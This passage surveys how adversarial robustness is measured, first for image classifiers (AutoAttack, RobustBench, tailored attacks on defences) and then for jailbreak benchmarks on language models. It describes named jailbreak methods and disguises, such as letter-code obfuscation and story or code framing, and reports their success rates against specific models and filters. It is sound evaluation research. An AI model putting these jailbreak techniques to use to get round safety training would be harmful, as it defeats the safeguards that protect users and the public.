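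| Level sets (2019) | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Bilateral adversarial training (2019) | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 | 58.6 |
| k-winners-take-all (2020) | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

The best attack differs from defence to defence, and an attack that does well against one can fail almost completely against another. FAB was the best single attack on two of these defences but did not fool k-winners-take-all on any image.

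Once a tester knows the best attack for a classifier, though, the other three add little. Across all 49 classifiers, the combined figure was never more than about 2.2 points below that of the best single attack. The three versions of PAIR gained far more from being combined. AutoAttack helps mainly because the tester doesn't have to guess which attack will work. Croce and Hein had to run all four attacks to learn that the version of PGD with the new loss was the safest choice for a tester who could run only one. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack, while the other three each fell behind by 59 points or more on some classifier.

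### RobustBench and the defences it excluded

AutoAttack became the standard test through RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) describes a site with more than 120 entries, most from published papers. The maintainers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on results reported by the classifiers' builders. To save time, they run the four attacks in sequence, each only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) still described AutoAttack as RobustBench's standard tool.

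RobustBench excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero (for example, because they round off the input), those that use randomness, and those that solve an optimization problem each time they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that such features often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust. No standard test worked reliably on these classifiers, so each would have needed its own attack. Those that use randomness also have no single robust accuracy, because they can give different answers to the same image. The team preferred reliable figures for fewer defences, acknowledged that this could bias the ranking, and promised to lift the restrictions if better tests appeared.

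AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of a classifier that meets these rules, so the team added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks. Square Attack uses less information than those attacks, so if it does better, the gradients are probably misleading. The only entry flagged at the time was k-winners-take-all. When the team ran Square Attack on it with 30 random starts instead of one, robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4%. RobustBench also invites outsiders to submit stronger attacks, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has obtained for each classifier.

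### The case against a fixed ensemble

Someone building a defence can keep running AutoAttack and adjusting the defence until it passes. Tramèr and colleagues state this problem as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. The same holds for any fixed list of attacks.

Researchers studied the papers and code for thirteen defences published at leading conferences, worked out where each defence was likely to be weak, and designed an attack for that weakness. All thirteen were less robust than their builders had reported, and no single strategy would have worked on all of them. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the same defences. On two of those, it succeeded only partly, while the tailored attacks broke the defence completely.

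An attack tailored to a defence can find more failures than AutoAttack. One example is the k-winners-take-all defence, which keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients over 20,000 random variations of the image to recover the overall trend. Their attack reduced robust accuracy from a published 50.0% to 0.16% on one version of the defence. Under AutoAttack, a different network with the same defence had a robust accuracy of 18.5%.

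AutoAttack did not apply directly to many of the other defences, including those that reject suspicious images. One of these added random noise to each image and checked whether the class scores shifted unusually. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that seek the smallest change produce images so close to the boundary between two classes that noise pushes them back across it. The defence could catch both kinds, so running both attacks would not have helped much. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the altered image's scores resemble those of an ordinary image from another class, which reduced the detection rate from the published 71.4% to zero.

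Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, produced an even larger gap. They put a small network in front of an existing classifier and trained it very briefly. The network barely changed the images but made the gradients almost useless. With one such model, AutoAttack's three gradient attacks left 92.4% robust accuracy, Square Attack lowered this to 41.0%, and a tailored attack lowered it to 15.2%. They then picked at random among three such models for each query, which made Square Attack fail as well. A version of AutoAttack adapted for randomness left 90.8% robust accuracy, while the tailored attack left 18.2%.

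For that attack, the team simply calculated the changes on the classifier without the extra network, then showed the altered images to the complete system. RobustBench would have excluded this system for its randomness, but anyone can download AutoAttack and run it on such a model. The only sign of a problem is a warning that Boytsov and colleagues describe as easy to miss.

### The case for a standard minimum

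Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible one, and their results support that use. If the defences' developers had run it, they would have caught 13 overestimates of more than 10 points before publication, without designing new attacks. Boytsov and colleagues, who built a system that defeats AutoAttack, still call automatic testing a useful baseline.

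Tailored attacks, however, depend on the skill of whoever designs them. Nearly all the thirteen defences had already faced attacks that their builders meant to be adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues at first thought one defence's builders had done everything right. That defence used a separate detector for each category, and the builders' attack tried to fool all of them, although fooling one was enough. Correcting this mistake lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11%. A defence that withstands its own builders' adaptive attack may therefore still fail against a better one, and two teams' adaptive results are hard to compare.

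The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Tramèr and colleagues accept existing attacks as a sanity check, although they want researchers to put their main effort into tailored ones. A good AutoAttack result shows only that a defence is worth an expert's time, and presenting it as proof of robustness is misleading.

### Ensembles that measure the smallest change

AutoAttack is also limited because each run tests only one cap on the size of the change. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues argue that this can put defences in the wrong order. One classifier may do better under small changes and another under larger ones, so the ranking depends on where the tester sets the cap. When they varied the cap on the overall size of the change, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers moved by at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking.

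Their alternative uses minimum-norm attacks, which, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the classifier on each image. If several attacks run on the same image, the tester keeps the smallest change any of them found, much like the minimum guess number for passwords. Once the tester has the size of that change for every image, they can calculate robust accuracy at any cap and draw the whole curve.

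The researchers began with a pool of seven methods, plus variants that start from random points or aim at particular wrong categories. Running everything would be very expensive, so they looked for a small ensemble that comes close to the full pool's result. They score an ensemble by the area under its robustness curve, where a smaller area means stronger attacks. Suppose the area would be 10 if every attack failed, the full pool reduces it to 4, and a small ensemble reduces it to 4.3. The ensemble's score is then

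(10 − 4.3) / (10 − 4) = 95%.

The procedure for building the ensemble starts with no attacks. At each step, it adds between 100 and 1,000 queries, in multiples of 100, to one attack, choosing the attack and number of queries that raise the average score most per added query. It stops when the budget runs out or no addition helps. The researchers used budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the network as one query. They built the ensembles on 17 classifiers and tested them on 13 others, where the average scores were within 0.4 percentage points of those on the first 17.

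Under the usual cap on how much each color value can change, the 4,000-query ensemble used 3,200 queries on minimum-norm versions of AutoAttack's PGD and 800 on one other method. In other ensembles, some methods received only 100 or 200 queries because more would rarely have improved their results. Giving every attack an equal share, as in the simple scheme for splitting password guesses, would have wasted much of the query budget.

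On the 13 new classifiers, the 12,000-query ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on 10 classifiers with a cap on each color value, 12 with a cap on the overall size of the change, and all 13 with a cap on the sum of the changes. Results were more mixed at the single cap size AutoAttack normally uses. With the cap on overall size, the new ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers, even with 4,000 queries, and at 12,000 it left robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average than AutoAttack did. With the more common cap on each color value, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five and was 0.2 points worse on average, even though AutoAttack used fewer queries.

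Robustness depended on the kind of change the attacker made as well as its size, which a single robustness figure does not show. The CIFAR-10 classifier that ranked first when the change to each color value was capped ranked in the bottom half under the other three measures of change, including one that counts how many pixels the attacker alters.

Adding queries can only lower measured robustness, so testers can stop early. If a new defence is already less robust after 4,000 queries than an older one is after 12,000, testing the new one further can't reverse the ranking. The ranking holds only for the attacks in the ensemble, since a new attack might lower the older defence's robustness more.

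The pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues say it can't fairly test defences that hide their gradients. Square Attack exposed the weakness of k-winners-take-all because it doesn't use gradients, so a tester who replaced AutoAttack with the new ensembles would lose that gradient-free check. A high score means that an ensemble comes close to the full pool, but an attack missing from the pool could still do much better.

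### What jailbreak tests lack

A program can score an image test without a judge by checking whether the classifier chose the wrong category and whether the change to the image stayed within the cap, so any two testers will get the same answer. For jailbreaks, however, "harmful" has no formal definition, as *Position* (2025) points out. Replies range from refusal through partial help to full compliance, and *AlcaTRAz* (2026) notes that researchers have no common standard for which replies count as successes.

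Jailbreak tests also have no equivalent of the cap on how much an attacker may change an image. Image researchers need the cap because a large enough change, such as replacing a cat with a dog, changes the correct answer. A language model should never give a harmful answer, whatever the prompt, so the attacker may write anything. Testers can count an attacker's attempts or queries, but they can't measure how far a jailbreak is from an ordinary request or say that they have tried everything within a given distance.

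A measurable cap on changes to an image also lets others check an attack. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) first reported a robust accuracy that was far too low, because a bug let their attack make changes ten times larger than allowed. The corrected attack still cut the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) discusses the same error and reports that, against a strong version of the defence, attacks within the cap often altered images so much that people mislabelled them too. The success criterion for images is exact, but it is valid only if changes within the cap leave the correct label the same, which is not always the case.

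RobustBench could also exclude randomized classifiers and those that need special attacks. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and many commercial ones have filters that reject suspicious inputs, much like the detectors AutoAttack couldn't test. A jailbreak benchmark with RobustBench's rules would leave out many of the systems people use.

The lack of an exact criterion matters more as an ensemble grows. Adding an attack to an image test can't create a false success, because the program checks every altered image in the same way. In a jailbreak test, each extra attacker produces more harmless replies that the judge might label harmful, so union coverage can rise from the judge's errors alone.

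## Thirty published jailbreak attacks run on ten language models

By early 2024, researchers had published many automated attackers, but each paper used its own test, so nobody could say which attackers were strongest. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work. Nobody had standardized the permitted length of the model's reply, which alone could change a success rate by up to 30%. They fixed the reply length, the judging method and a set of 510 requests, then ran 18 attackers on 33 models. Every attacker did badly on at least one model, and none of the models held up well against all the attackers.

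The team also trained a model to resist GCG, a white-box attacker that follows gradients. GCG then succeeded 5.9% of the time, compared with about 30% on the Llama 2 models, which had been the hardest to attack. The training helped less against attackers that work differently, such as PAIR, so testing with GCG alone would have overstated the improvement.

In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) added an archive of the prompts each attacker produced and a public leaderboard built on RobustBench's code. They used the same 100 requests and judge for every attacker but did not fix the attackers' code, because they expected good attackers to change with each defence. Their first four attackers succeeded on an average of 23% of requests to Llama 2, but almost all of those successes came from one attacker, with one at 90%, one at 3% and two at 0%.

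Both lists of attackers became outdated quickly. One archived attacker, a popular ready-made template, succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open model, but never on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably patched its models against it. They also hoped developers would train on the archived prompts, which would make models safer but the prompts a weaker test. New attackers kept appearing, and an engineer usually had to read each paper and adapt the method by hand before a benchmark could run it.

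### Rebuilding the attackers from their papers

*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) automates the work of rebuilding attackers from published papers. One language model plans a program from the paper and any published code, a second writes the program, and a third checks it against the plan. This took 28 minutes per attacker on average. The system rebuilt 30 attackers from 26 papers, and all but four of the attackers are newer than HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

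To check the copies, the researchers ran each one in conditions close to those of its original paper and compared the success rates. The copies scored 0.26 percentage points higher on average, but only because errors in both directions cancelled out. The typical gap was 5.7 points, and individual copies ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. The researchers repaired a copy again if it fell more than 10 points short, but not if it overshot. That bias is reasonable in a safety test, which needs strong attacks.

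Access to the original code made some attackers much more successful. The researchers built five attackers twice, once from the paper alone and once with the code as well. The code raised mean success from 66.5% to 86.3%, above the 77.0% reported in the papers. Two attackers gained only about 5 percentage points, while GTA, a complicated one that adjusts to the target's replies, gained 48.6. The code mostly supplied details that the papers left out, such as default values and rules for retrying, so it helped much as tuning helped the password crackers.

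These five attackers probably overstate the usual effect, because the researchers chose them partly for how far the copies had exceeded the published results. A comparison across all thirty shows a smaller difference in the same direction. Eight attackers had no usable code, and their copies averaged 4.5 points below the published rates, while copies of the other 22 averaged 2.0 points above. The model used for the planning step also affected results, with GTA's success rate falling from 100% to 46% when the researchers switched to a different planner.

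### Low averages and high worst cases

Fang and colleagues then ran all thirty attackers on ten models. The requests came from AdvBench, a widely used set from 2023, and GPT-4o judged the replies. The table shows the results for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Mean rate | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Attackers that never succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.8% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
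| GPT-5.1 | 29.5% | 0% | 94% | 6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.13% | 0% | 82% | 15 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, looks very safe on average, but two attackers often succeeded against it. Mousetrap succeeded on 82% of requests and RTS-Attack on 51.1%, while the other 28 averaged 5%. Of all thirty, half never succeeded and only five reached 20%. A tester who picked five of the thirty at random would miss both Mousetrap and RTS-Attack 69% of the time.

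Broken programs can't explain the zeros, because all thirty attackers succeeded on at least half of the requests to GPT-3.5-Turbo.

By mean rate, GPT-5.1 appears three times as vulnerable as GPT-OSS-120B. Their best single rates, 94% and 82%, are much closer.

The same figures put limits on union coverage, provided that all the attackers faced the same requests. Fang and colleagues used one test set throughout, but they don't say how many requests it had, and their program excludes a request from the success rate if a call to a model fails. The set probably had about 50 requests, since nearly all the rates they quote for individual attackers are even whole numbers. A rate of 51.1% is impossible with exactly 50 requests, so a few calls probably failed. The limits below could therefore be off by a few percentage points.

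For GPT-5.1, union coverage must lie between 94% and 100%. For GPT-OSS-120B, it must lie between 82% and 100%, because the thirty rates add up to 274% and so don't lower the upper limit. If Mousetrap and RTS-Attack succeeded independently of each other, those two alone would cover

1 − (1 − 0.82) × (1 − 0.511) = 91.2%

of the requests.

A score of zero also leaves some doubt when there are only about 50 requests. An attacker with a 5% chance of success on each request would fail on all of them about 8% of the time.

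### Search methods and disguises

Fang and colleagues classified the attackers by how they search for a working prompt and how they disguise the request. Just over half write a single prompt and stop. Sampling attackers produce many random versions, while feedback attackers revise their prompts based on the target's replies. A few change their approach between attempts without using those replies. The disguises include rewording the request, setting it in a story or a report, giving it a formal structure such as code, and obfuscating it so the target has to reconstruct it. Some attackers combine several disguises.

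On GPT-4, feedback attackers succeeded 71.5% of the time on average and sampling attackers 45.0%. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with 26.8% for feedback and 50.9% for sampling. A tester who chose feedback attackers because they did well on GPT-4 would have made GPT-5.1 look much safer than it was. Fang and colleagues suggest that feedback helps only when a model's refusals contain information the attacker can use, which is plausible but untested.

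Only five of the thirty attackers use sampling, and two of those are versions of one method, JailCon, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three averaged 23.5%, slightly less than the feedback attackers. Something particular to JailCon, rather than sampling in general, may therefore explain the reversal.

Averages for each kind of disguise can be just as misleading. On GPT-5.1, attackers that used formal structures averaged 65.2%, while those that used obfuscation averaged 26.0%. Yet JailCon, the most successful attacker on that model, uses obfuscation, so a tester who ran only the kind of disguise with the highest average would have missed it.

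JailCon could not represent the other attackers either. The version that scored 94% on GPT-5.1 scored 100% on Qwen3-14B and zero on GPT-OSS-120B. Attacks using formal structures also did badly on GPT-OSS-120B, averaging 2.1%. The best attackers on that model were Mousetrap, a sampling attacker that uses obfuscation, and RTS-Attack, which writes a single prompt and sets the request in a report.

Each attacker kept the budget from its own paper, so the comparisons are not at equal budgets. PAIR and GTA, both feedback attackers, used far more tokens per request than several attackers with competitive success rates. The results show how well the attackers did as published, but not which kind of search works best on a given budget.

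### What the thirty attackers leave out

None of the ten models is current, and the attackers' settings are in a sense even older. In 29 of the 30 cases, the settings matched a test on GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The exception was Mousetrap, which used settings that matched a test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and did best of all the attackers on GPT-OSS-120B. One case is weak evidence, but some of the other attackers might well do better on newer models after retuning.

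The researchers included only text attacks that work with little or no access to a model's internals. Anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B and use its gradients to attack it, so the test leaves out an option that real adversaries have. It also leaves out image attacks, although many models accept images.

GPT-4o was the only judge in the ten-model comparison, so its errors could have inflated the success rates, and union coverage most of all.

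The requests are also a limitation. One of HarmBench's creators searched Google for answers to 20 random AdvBench requests and found answers to half. A high success rate on AdvBench shows that a model's refusals can fail, but some of the answers would tell an attacker little they couldn't already look up.

### How concentrated each attacker's success is

Xu and colleagues measured how much each attacker's success depends on particular models. Their test framework, Security Cube, uses a concentration index borrowed from economics. To calculate it, they add up an attacker's success rates on all the models, work out each model's share of that total, and add the squares of the shares:

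concentration = Σ (rate on model i / sum of rates on all models)²

An attacker that does equally well on all ten models scores 10 × 0.1² = 0.10, while one that succeeds on only one model scores 1.

Their thirteen attackers scored between 0.11 and 0.16, so no attacker's success came from just one or two models. ActorBreaker and CodeAttacker, which disguises requests as code, were among the most even at 0.11, and both succeeded at least 25% of the time on every model. But the index barely rises when an attacker fails completely on one model. Equal success on nine models and none on the tenth gives 9 × (1/9)² = 0.111. LLM-Adaptive scored only 0.16 although it failed almost completely on four models. Testers need the separate success rates to find the models on which an attacker fails.

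LLM-Adaptive was the best or joint best attacker on six of the ten models, but it rarely succeeded on the other four, which had the lowest mean success rates. Three different attackers came first on those four. LLM-Adaptive's results on the other six might have led a tester to choose it to represent the whole set.

| Model | Mean of 13 attackers | Best single rate | Best attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
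| o1-mini | 16.8% | 68.5% | ReNeLLM |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23.2% | 79.5% | ReNeLLM |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.6% | 64.0% | GPTFuzzer |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 35.1% | 73.0% | ActorBreaker |

The models' safety ranking depends on the measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks second by mean rate, behind o1-mini, but last by best single rate, where Gemini 2.0 Flash is the safest.

The best attacker also depended on the requests. Xu and colleagues first used 200 requests from HarmBench, then repeated the test on nine of the models with new requests in case the newer models had seen HarmBench in training. ActorBreaker now beat ReNeLLM on both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The change was much larger on Qwen2.5-Max, where ReNeLLM and LLM-Adaptive went from no successes on the HarmBench requests to 66% and 74% on the new ones.

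Training on HarmBench probably doesn't explain such a jump. When the team deliberately trained two older models on it, success rates fell by 28 points on HarmBench and 26 points on the new requests. A fault in the first run could also have produced the two zeros. Whatever the cause, the original zeros were poor evidence that Qwen2.5-Max could resist those attackers.

Results for defences were equally uneven. Xu and colleagues added five defences, one at a time, to small models from Mistral and Meta, and measured what share of each attacker's original success rate the defence removed. On Meta's model, the filter LlamaGuard removed all of LLM-Adaptive's success and none of PAIR's, so a test with only one of these attackers would have made the filter look either completely effective or completely ineffective.

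The strongest defence, Hidden State Guard, checks the model's internal activity for signs of a jailbreak. On both models, it cut the success rates of eleven attackers by at least 96%. It did much worse against Multijail, which translates requests into other languages, and against ActorBreaker. Without the defence, ActorBreaker succeeded on 76% of requests to the Mistral model. The defence cut that rate by only 32%, so ActorBreaker would still have succeeded on about half the requests.

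## Different settings of the same jailbreak attack

Most of the comparisons so far gave each attacker a single setting, usually the one its inventors recommended. But many attack programs have several options, such as how many rounds to run or how many examples to put in the prompt, and each combination is in effect a separate attacker. In a paper published in May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal measured how much a tester misses by running only one combination. They found gaps of 18 to 33 percentage points between the best single setting and all settings combined, and they want researchers to report results for every setting they try.

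### Nine settings of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning

The team took 100 requests from HarmBench, spread across its kinds of harm. For PAIR, it combined three templates, which are different instructions for the model that rewrites the prompts, with three limits on the number of rounds. It ran all nine combinations on Mistral-7B and on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba. PAIR normally follows several lines of revision in parallel, but the team allowed only one so that parallel tries would not obscure the effects of the template and the number of rounds.

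The other attack was bijection learning, which Huang, Li and Tang (2024) introduced in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*. It teaches the model an invented letter code in the prompt and then makes the harmful request in that code. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal varied how many of the 26 letters the code left unchanged and how many examples the prompt contained. They tried six values for each, making 36 settings, on the same two models and on Llama-3.1-8B.

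| Attack | Model | Best single rate | Union coverage | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 69% | 88% | 19 |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 93% | 18 |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 81% | 100% | 19 |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 85% | 33 |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 43% | 26 |

Llama-3.1-8B looks fairly resistant if the tester reports only the most successful of the 36 attack settings, but an attacker who tried all of them would have succeeded on two and a half times as many requests.

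Papers on new attacks often show how the success rate changes with the settings, mainly to justify the chosen settings. But Maple, Kumar and Tapwal point out that these papers rarely give the results for each request, which are needed to calculate union coverage. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the 36 success rates add up to 97%, so judging from the rates alone, union coverage could be anywhere from 17% to 97%.

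All three models are small and open-weight, and none is close to the current frontier. The team left out closed models because running every setting through a paid interface would have cost too much. They expect similar gaps for other attacks with adjustable settings, but have tested only these two.

### The Variant Sensitivity Measure

To show how typical the best setting is, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose a Variant Sensitivity Measure:

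(best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

A score of 0 means that every setting did equally well, and a score near 1 means that the best setting did far better than the average one. PAIR's nine settings on Mistral-7B had a best rate of 69% and a mean of 39.7%, which gives

(69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.42.

Bijection learning scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on the three models.

Most of PAIR's 0.42 comes from the number of rounds. The three templates averaged 20% with one round and 59% with three, which is unsurprising because more rounds give PAIR more chances to revise its prompt. The choice of template made only a modest difference. The measure is 0.17 among the one-round settings and (69 − 59) / 69, or 0.14, among the three-round settings.

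The measure also depends on how many useless settings the tester includes. On Qwen3-0.6B, 24 of the 36 bijection settings never succeeded, so the mean was 7.1% and the measure was 0.86. Leaving out those 24 would have raised the mean to 21.3% and lowered the measure to 0.59, without changing the best rate or union coverage. The highest possible score, which occurs when only one setting works, also rises with the number of settings, from 0.89 with nine to 0.97 with 36.

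This weakens one of the uses the paper suggests. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal imagine two attacks, one with a best rate of 80% and a sensitivity of 0.8, the other with a best rate of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2. The first would average only 16% across its settings and the second 40%, so it is no longer obvious which is stronger. That comparison is fair only if both research teams explored their settings in a similar way, and nothing requires them to.

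The measure works better as a warning about poor tuning. A tester who picked one of the 36 bijection settings for Qwen3-0.6B at random would have had a two-in-three chance of measuring a zero success rate.

### Whether PAIR's templates find different requests

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal attribute the gap between the best rate and union coverage to different settings succeeding on different requests. A tester needs a variety of templates if each one works well on its own kind of request, but if the templates are more or less interchangeable, running one of them several times would do just as well.

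With one round on Mistral-7B, the three templates together covered 48% of requests, almost exactly what the independence formula predicts. If the templates tended to succeed on different requests, they would overlap less and cover more, up to 60% with no overlap.

With three rounds, they covered 88% instead of the predicted 93%. If their successes were independent, a shortfall this large would occur only about one time in a hundred.

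Three templates with identical strengths would produce the same one-round result. Suppose each template had a 20% chance of succeeding on every request. Each run would succeed on a different set of requests by luck, and three runs together would cover 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%, of the requests. Anyone comparing the results would see many requests on which only one template had succeeded, and might conclude that each template had its own strengths.

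The figures don't rule out specialties either, because a core of hard requests could have cancelled out their effect on union coverage.

Separating the effect of variety from that of extra tries would require running the best template as many times as all the templates combined. The paper has no such control, and we can't infer from its results how one would have turned out. If the best one-round template succeeded on the same 24% of requests every time, three runs would still cover 24%. If it had a 24% chance on every request, three runs would cover about 56%. The three different templates covered 48%, which is inside that range, so they may have done better or worse than repetition. With three rounds, the control's range is 69% to 97%, and the observed 88% is again inside it.

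Chouldechova and colleagues ran this kind of control on another attack, which varies how the model picks its words. They compared 49 settings with 49 repeats of one setting and concluded that the attack's apparent advantage came from repeated tries under highly random settings. Nguyen and colleagues also want researchers to compare attacks at equal numbers of responses. Extra tries are therefore a serious rival explanation for PAIR, though neither paper settles the question.

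### A letter code that changes no letters

A stranger problem with the bijection learning results is that, on all three models, the strongest setting left all 26 letters unchanged. For the two models with lower coverage, the table gives the range of success rates in each group of settings and the share of requests on which at least one setting in the group succeeded.

| Letters left unchanged | Number of settings | Qwen3-0.6B, range | Qwen3-0.6B, union | Llama-3.1-8B, range | Llama-3.1-8B, union |
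|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | 24 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 6 | 2–4% | 12% | 4–8% | 16% |
| 26 | 6 | 33–52% | 83% | 1–17% | 31% |
| All settings | 36 | 0–52% | 85% | 0–17% | 43% |

As Huang and colleagues note when describing the attack, a code that changes no letters is ordinary English. The model still sees examples of the supposed code, but the request is in plain text, so these successes can't come from hiding it. They may come from the unusual prompt around the request, or the models may have been willing to answer some of the requests anyway.

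Sending each request without a jailbreak, the same number of times, would help separate these explanations. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) includes such a baseline, with ten runs of each request.

Huang and colleagues found a different pattern on Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two larger models from 2024. On these models, the attack worked best when the code changed a moderate number of letters, and less well when the code was very easy or very hard. When a code was too hard, models often produced jumbled text or repeated the input instead of refusing. The 24 settings that failed completely on Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B changed at least half the alphabet, so they probably failed because the models couldn't decode the request. Those failures are poor evidence of resistance, and because of them, the 36 settings don't reliably predict how bijection learning would perform on a more capable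 model.

The plain-text settings nearly provide the missing control because they differ only in the number of examples. On Qwen3-0.6B, the best of them succeeded on 52% of requests, and at least one of the six succeeded on 83%. That difference accounts for 31 of the 33 points between the best rate and full union coverage. On Mistral-7B, the same comparison went from 81% to 95%, or 14 of the 19 points. So on these two models, most of the gain came without changing the code.

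The number of examples can matter a good deal, so the settings aren't exact repeats of one another. On Llama-3.1-8B, the plain-text rate was 1% with one example and 17% with two. On Mistral-7B, some of the settings that changed most of the letters succeeded on 17% to 28% of requests with one example but on almost none with two or more. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal conclude that some requests are vulnerable only under particular combinations of settings. That may be true, but the 30 settings that changed any letters added only five requests to the 95 that plain text had already covered.

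The results on Llama-3.1-8B are better evidence that settings can differ in which requests they succeed on. Together, the six plain-text settings succeeded on 31% of requests. If their successes were independent, they would have reached 49%, so they tended to succeed on the same requests. The partly encoded settings, which left 18 letters unchanged, also overlapped heavily with each other. But of the 16 requests they succeeded on, the plain-text settings had succeeded on only four, close to the five expected by chance. Every plain-text setting had failed on the other 12.

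If the same requests were easier whatever the code, the two groups should have shared more than four. Changing eight letters therefore seems to have changed which requests worked, which is clearer evidence of a real difference between settings than anything in the PAIR figures. The numbers are small, though, and some of those 12 requests might also have worked with six more plain-text tries.

With 36 settings, the judge's errors could also have inflated union coverage. Huang and colleagues found that an automatic judge produced many false positives, so they had people check every reply it marked as unsafe. On Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.1-8B, the 24 failed settings had no recorded successes in a total of 4,800 tests, so the judge can't have been mislabeling replies at random. But garbled text and refusals may be easy to judge, and the judge could make more mistakes on fluent answers to plain-text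 requests.

### Whether a defender needs more than the best rate

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal think the strongest argument against their proposal is that the best success rate is the right one to report because it shows what an attacker can do. They agree that it correctly describes the strongest single setting and that researchers should keep reporting it, but a real attacker can try another setting when one fails. They would add union coverage to show how many requests are exposed in total, and the sensitivity measure to show whether the best setting is typical.

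The argument for union coverage is convincing even if the settings aren't complementary. Someone who gets a harmful answer on the twentieth try has it whether the new setting helped or the model was just inconsistent. A developer who expects attackers to try all 36 bijection settings on Llama-3.1-8B should plan for a success rate of at least 43%, and the best single setting's rate of 17% would be badly misleading.

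But 43% may underestimate how often an attacker with 36 tries would succeed. If each attempt with the best setting had a 17% chance of succeeding on any request, 36 attempts would succeed on more than 99% of requests. The real figure could be far lower, since the plain-text settings kept succeeding on the same requests. Without the control, nobody knows whether variety or repetition is the greater danger. If repetition is enough, the developer may reduce the risk more by limiting repeated attempts than by training the model against each variant.

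The case for the sensitivity measure is weaker, because attackers can read the published papers and start with the best setting reported. The average success rate across settings matters mainly to an attacker who faces a new model and doesn't know which setting suits it. Even that attacker can use results from other models. The two best settings on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 33% and 37% of requests to Qwen3-0.6B, far above that model's average of 7.1%, though below its best rate of 52%.

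Maple, Kumar and Tapwal also warn that a defender who sees only the best result may patch the model against that one setting and leave it vulnerable to other settings. They didn't test this by patching a model and attacking it again, but it is plausible, since HarmBench's training against GCG helped less against attackers that worked differently.

Researchers would only have to report the settings they had actually run, and many already run several before choosing one. This is a good answer to the complaint that reporting several settings would cost too much.

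Maple is also the lead author of the MLCommons benchmark, which appeared five months later and took a more conventional approach. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that one setting may not represent a whole attack, but they still use the attack success rate because it is widely used and allows comparison with earlier work. For each attack, they tried a range of documented settings on about 15 separate requests and three models, then chose the settings with the highest success rates.

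That procedure guards against the worst tuning mistakes, such as picking one of the 24 bijection settings that never worked on two of the models. It is less reliable for choosing between settings that perform similarly, because with 15 requests, one success changes the attack's success rate on a model by almost seven percentage points. The chosen settings may also suit the three development models better than the eight benchmark models.

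## How the judge and the number of attempts change the result

An ensemble of attackers can correct an overly reassuring result from one weak attacker, but it can also make a target look weaker than it is. Each added attacker increases the number of attempts, so the target has more chances to produce a harmful answer and the judge has more chances to mistake a harmless answer for a success.

The extra harmful answers found by making more attempts are real. The 1% chance per attempt in the earlier example becomes about a 60% chance of at least one harmful answer over 90 independent attempts. Such a rate misleads only if a tester compares it with a rate from fewer attempts or attributes it to the variety of attackers. A judge's mistakes are worse because they add successes that never happened.

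### How small judging errors add up

Suppose a target resists every attack, and the judge wrongly reports success on 2% of failed attempts. One attacker with ten attempts per request would appear to succeed on

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

of requests. Three such attackers, with 30 attempts between them, would appear to succeed on

1 − 0.98^30 = 45%.

The tester would conclude that the two extra attackers had exposed a serious weakness, although the target never gave a harmful answer.

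The same errors make models that resist jailbreaks well and models that resist them poorly look more alike. If the three attackers really succeed on 10% of requests to one model and 30% to another, the measured figures would be about 51% and 62%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to 11.

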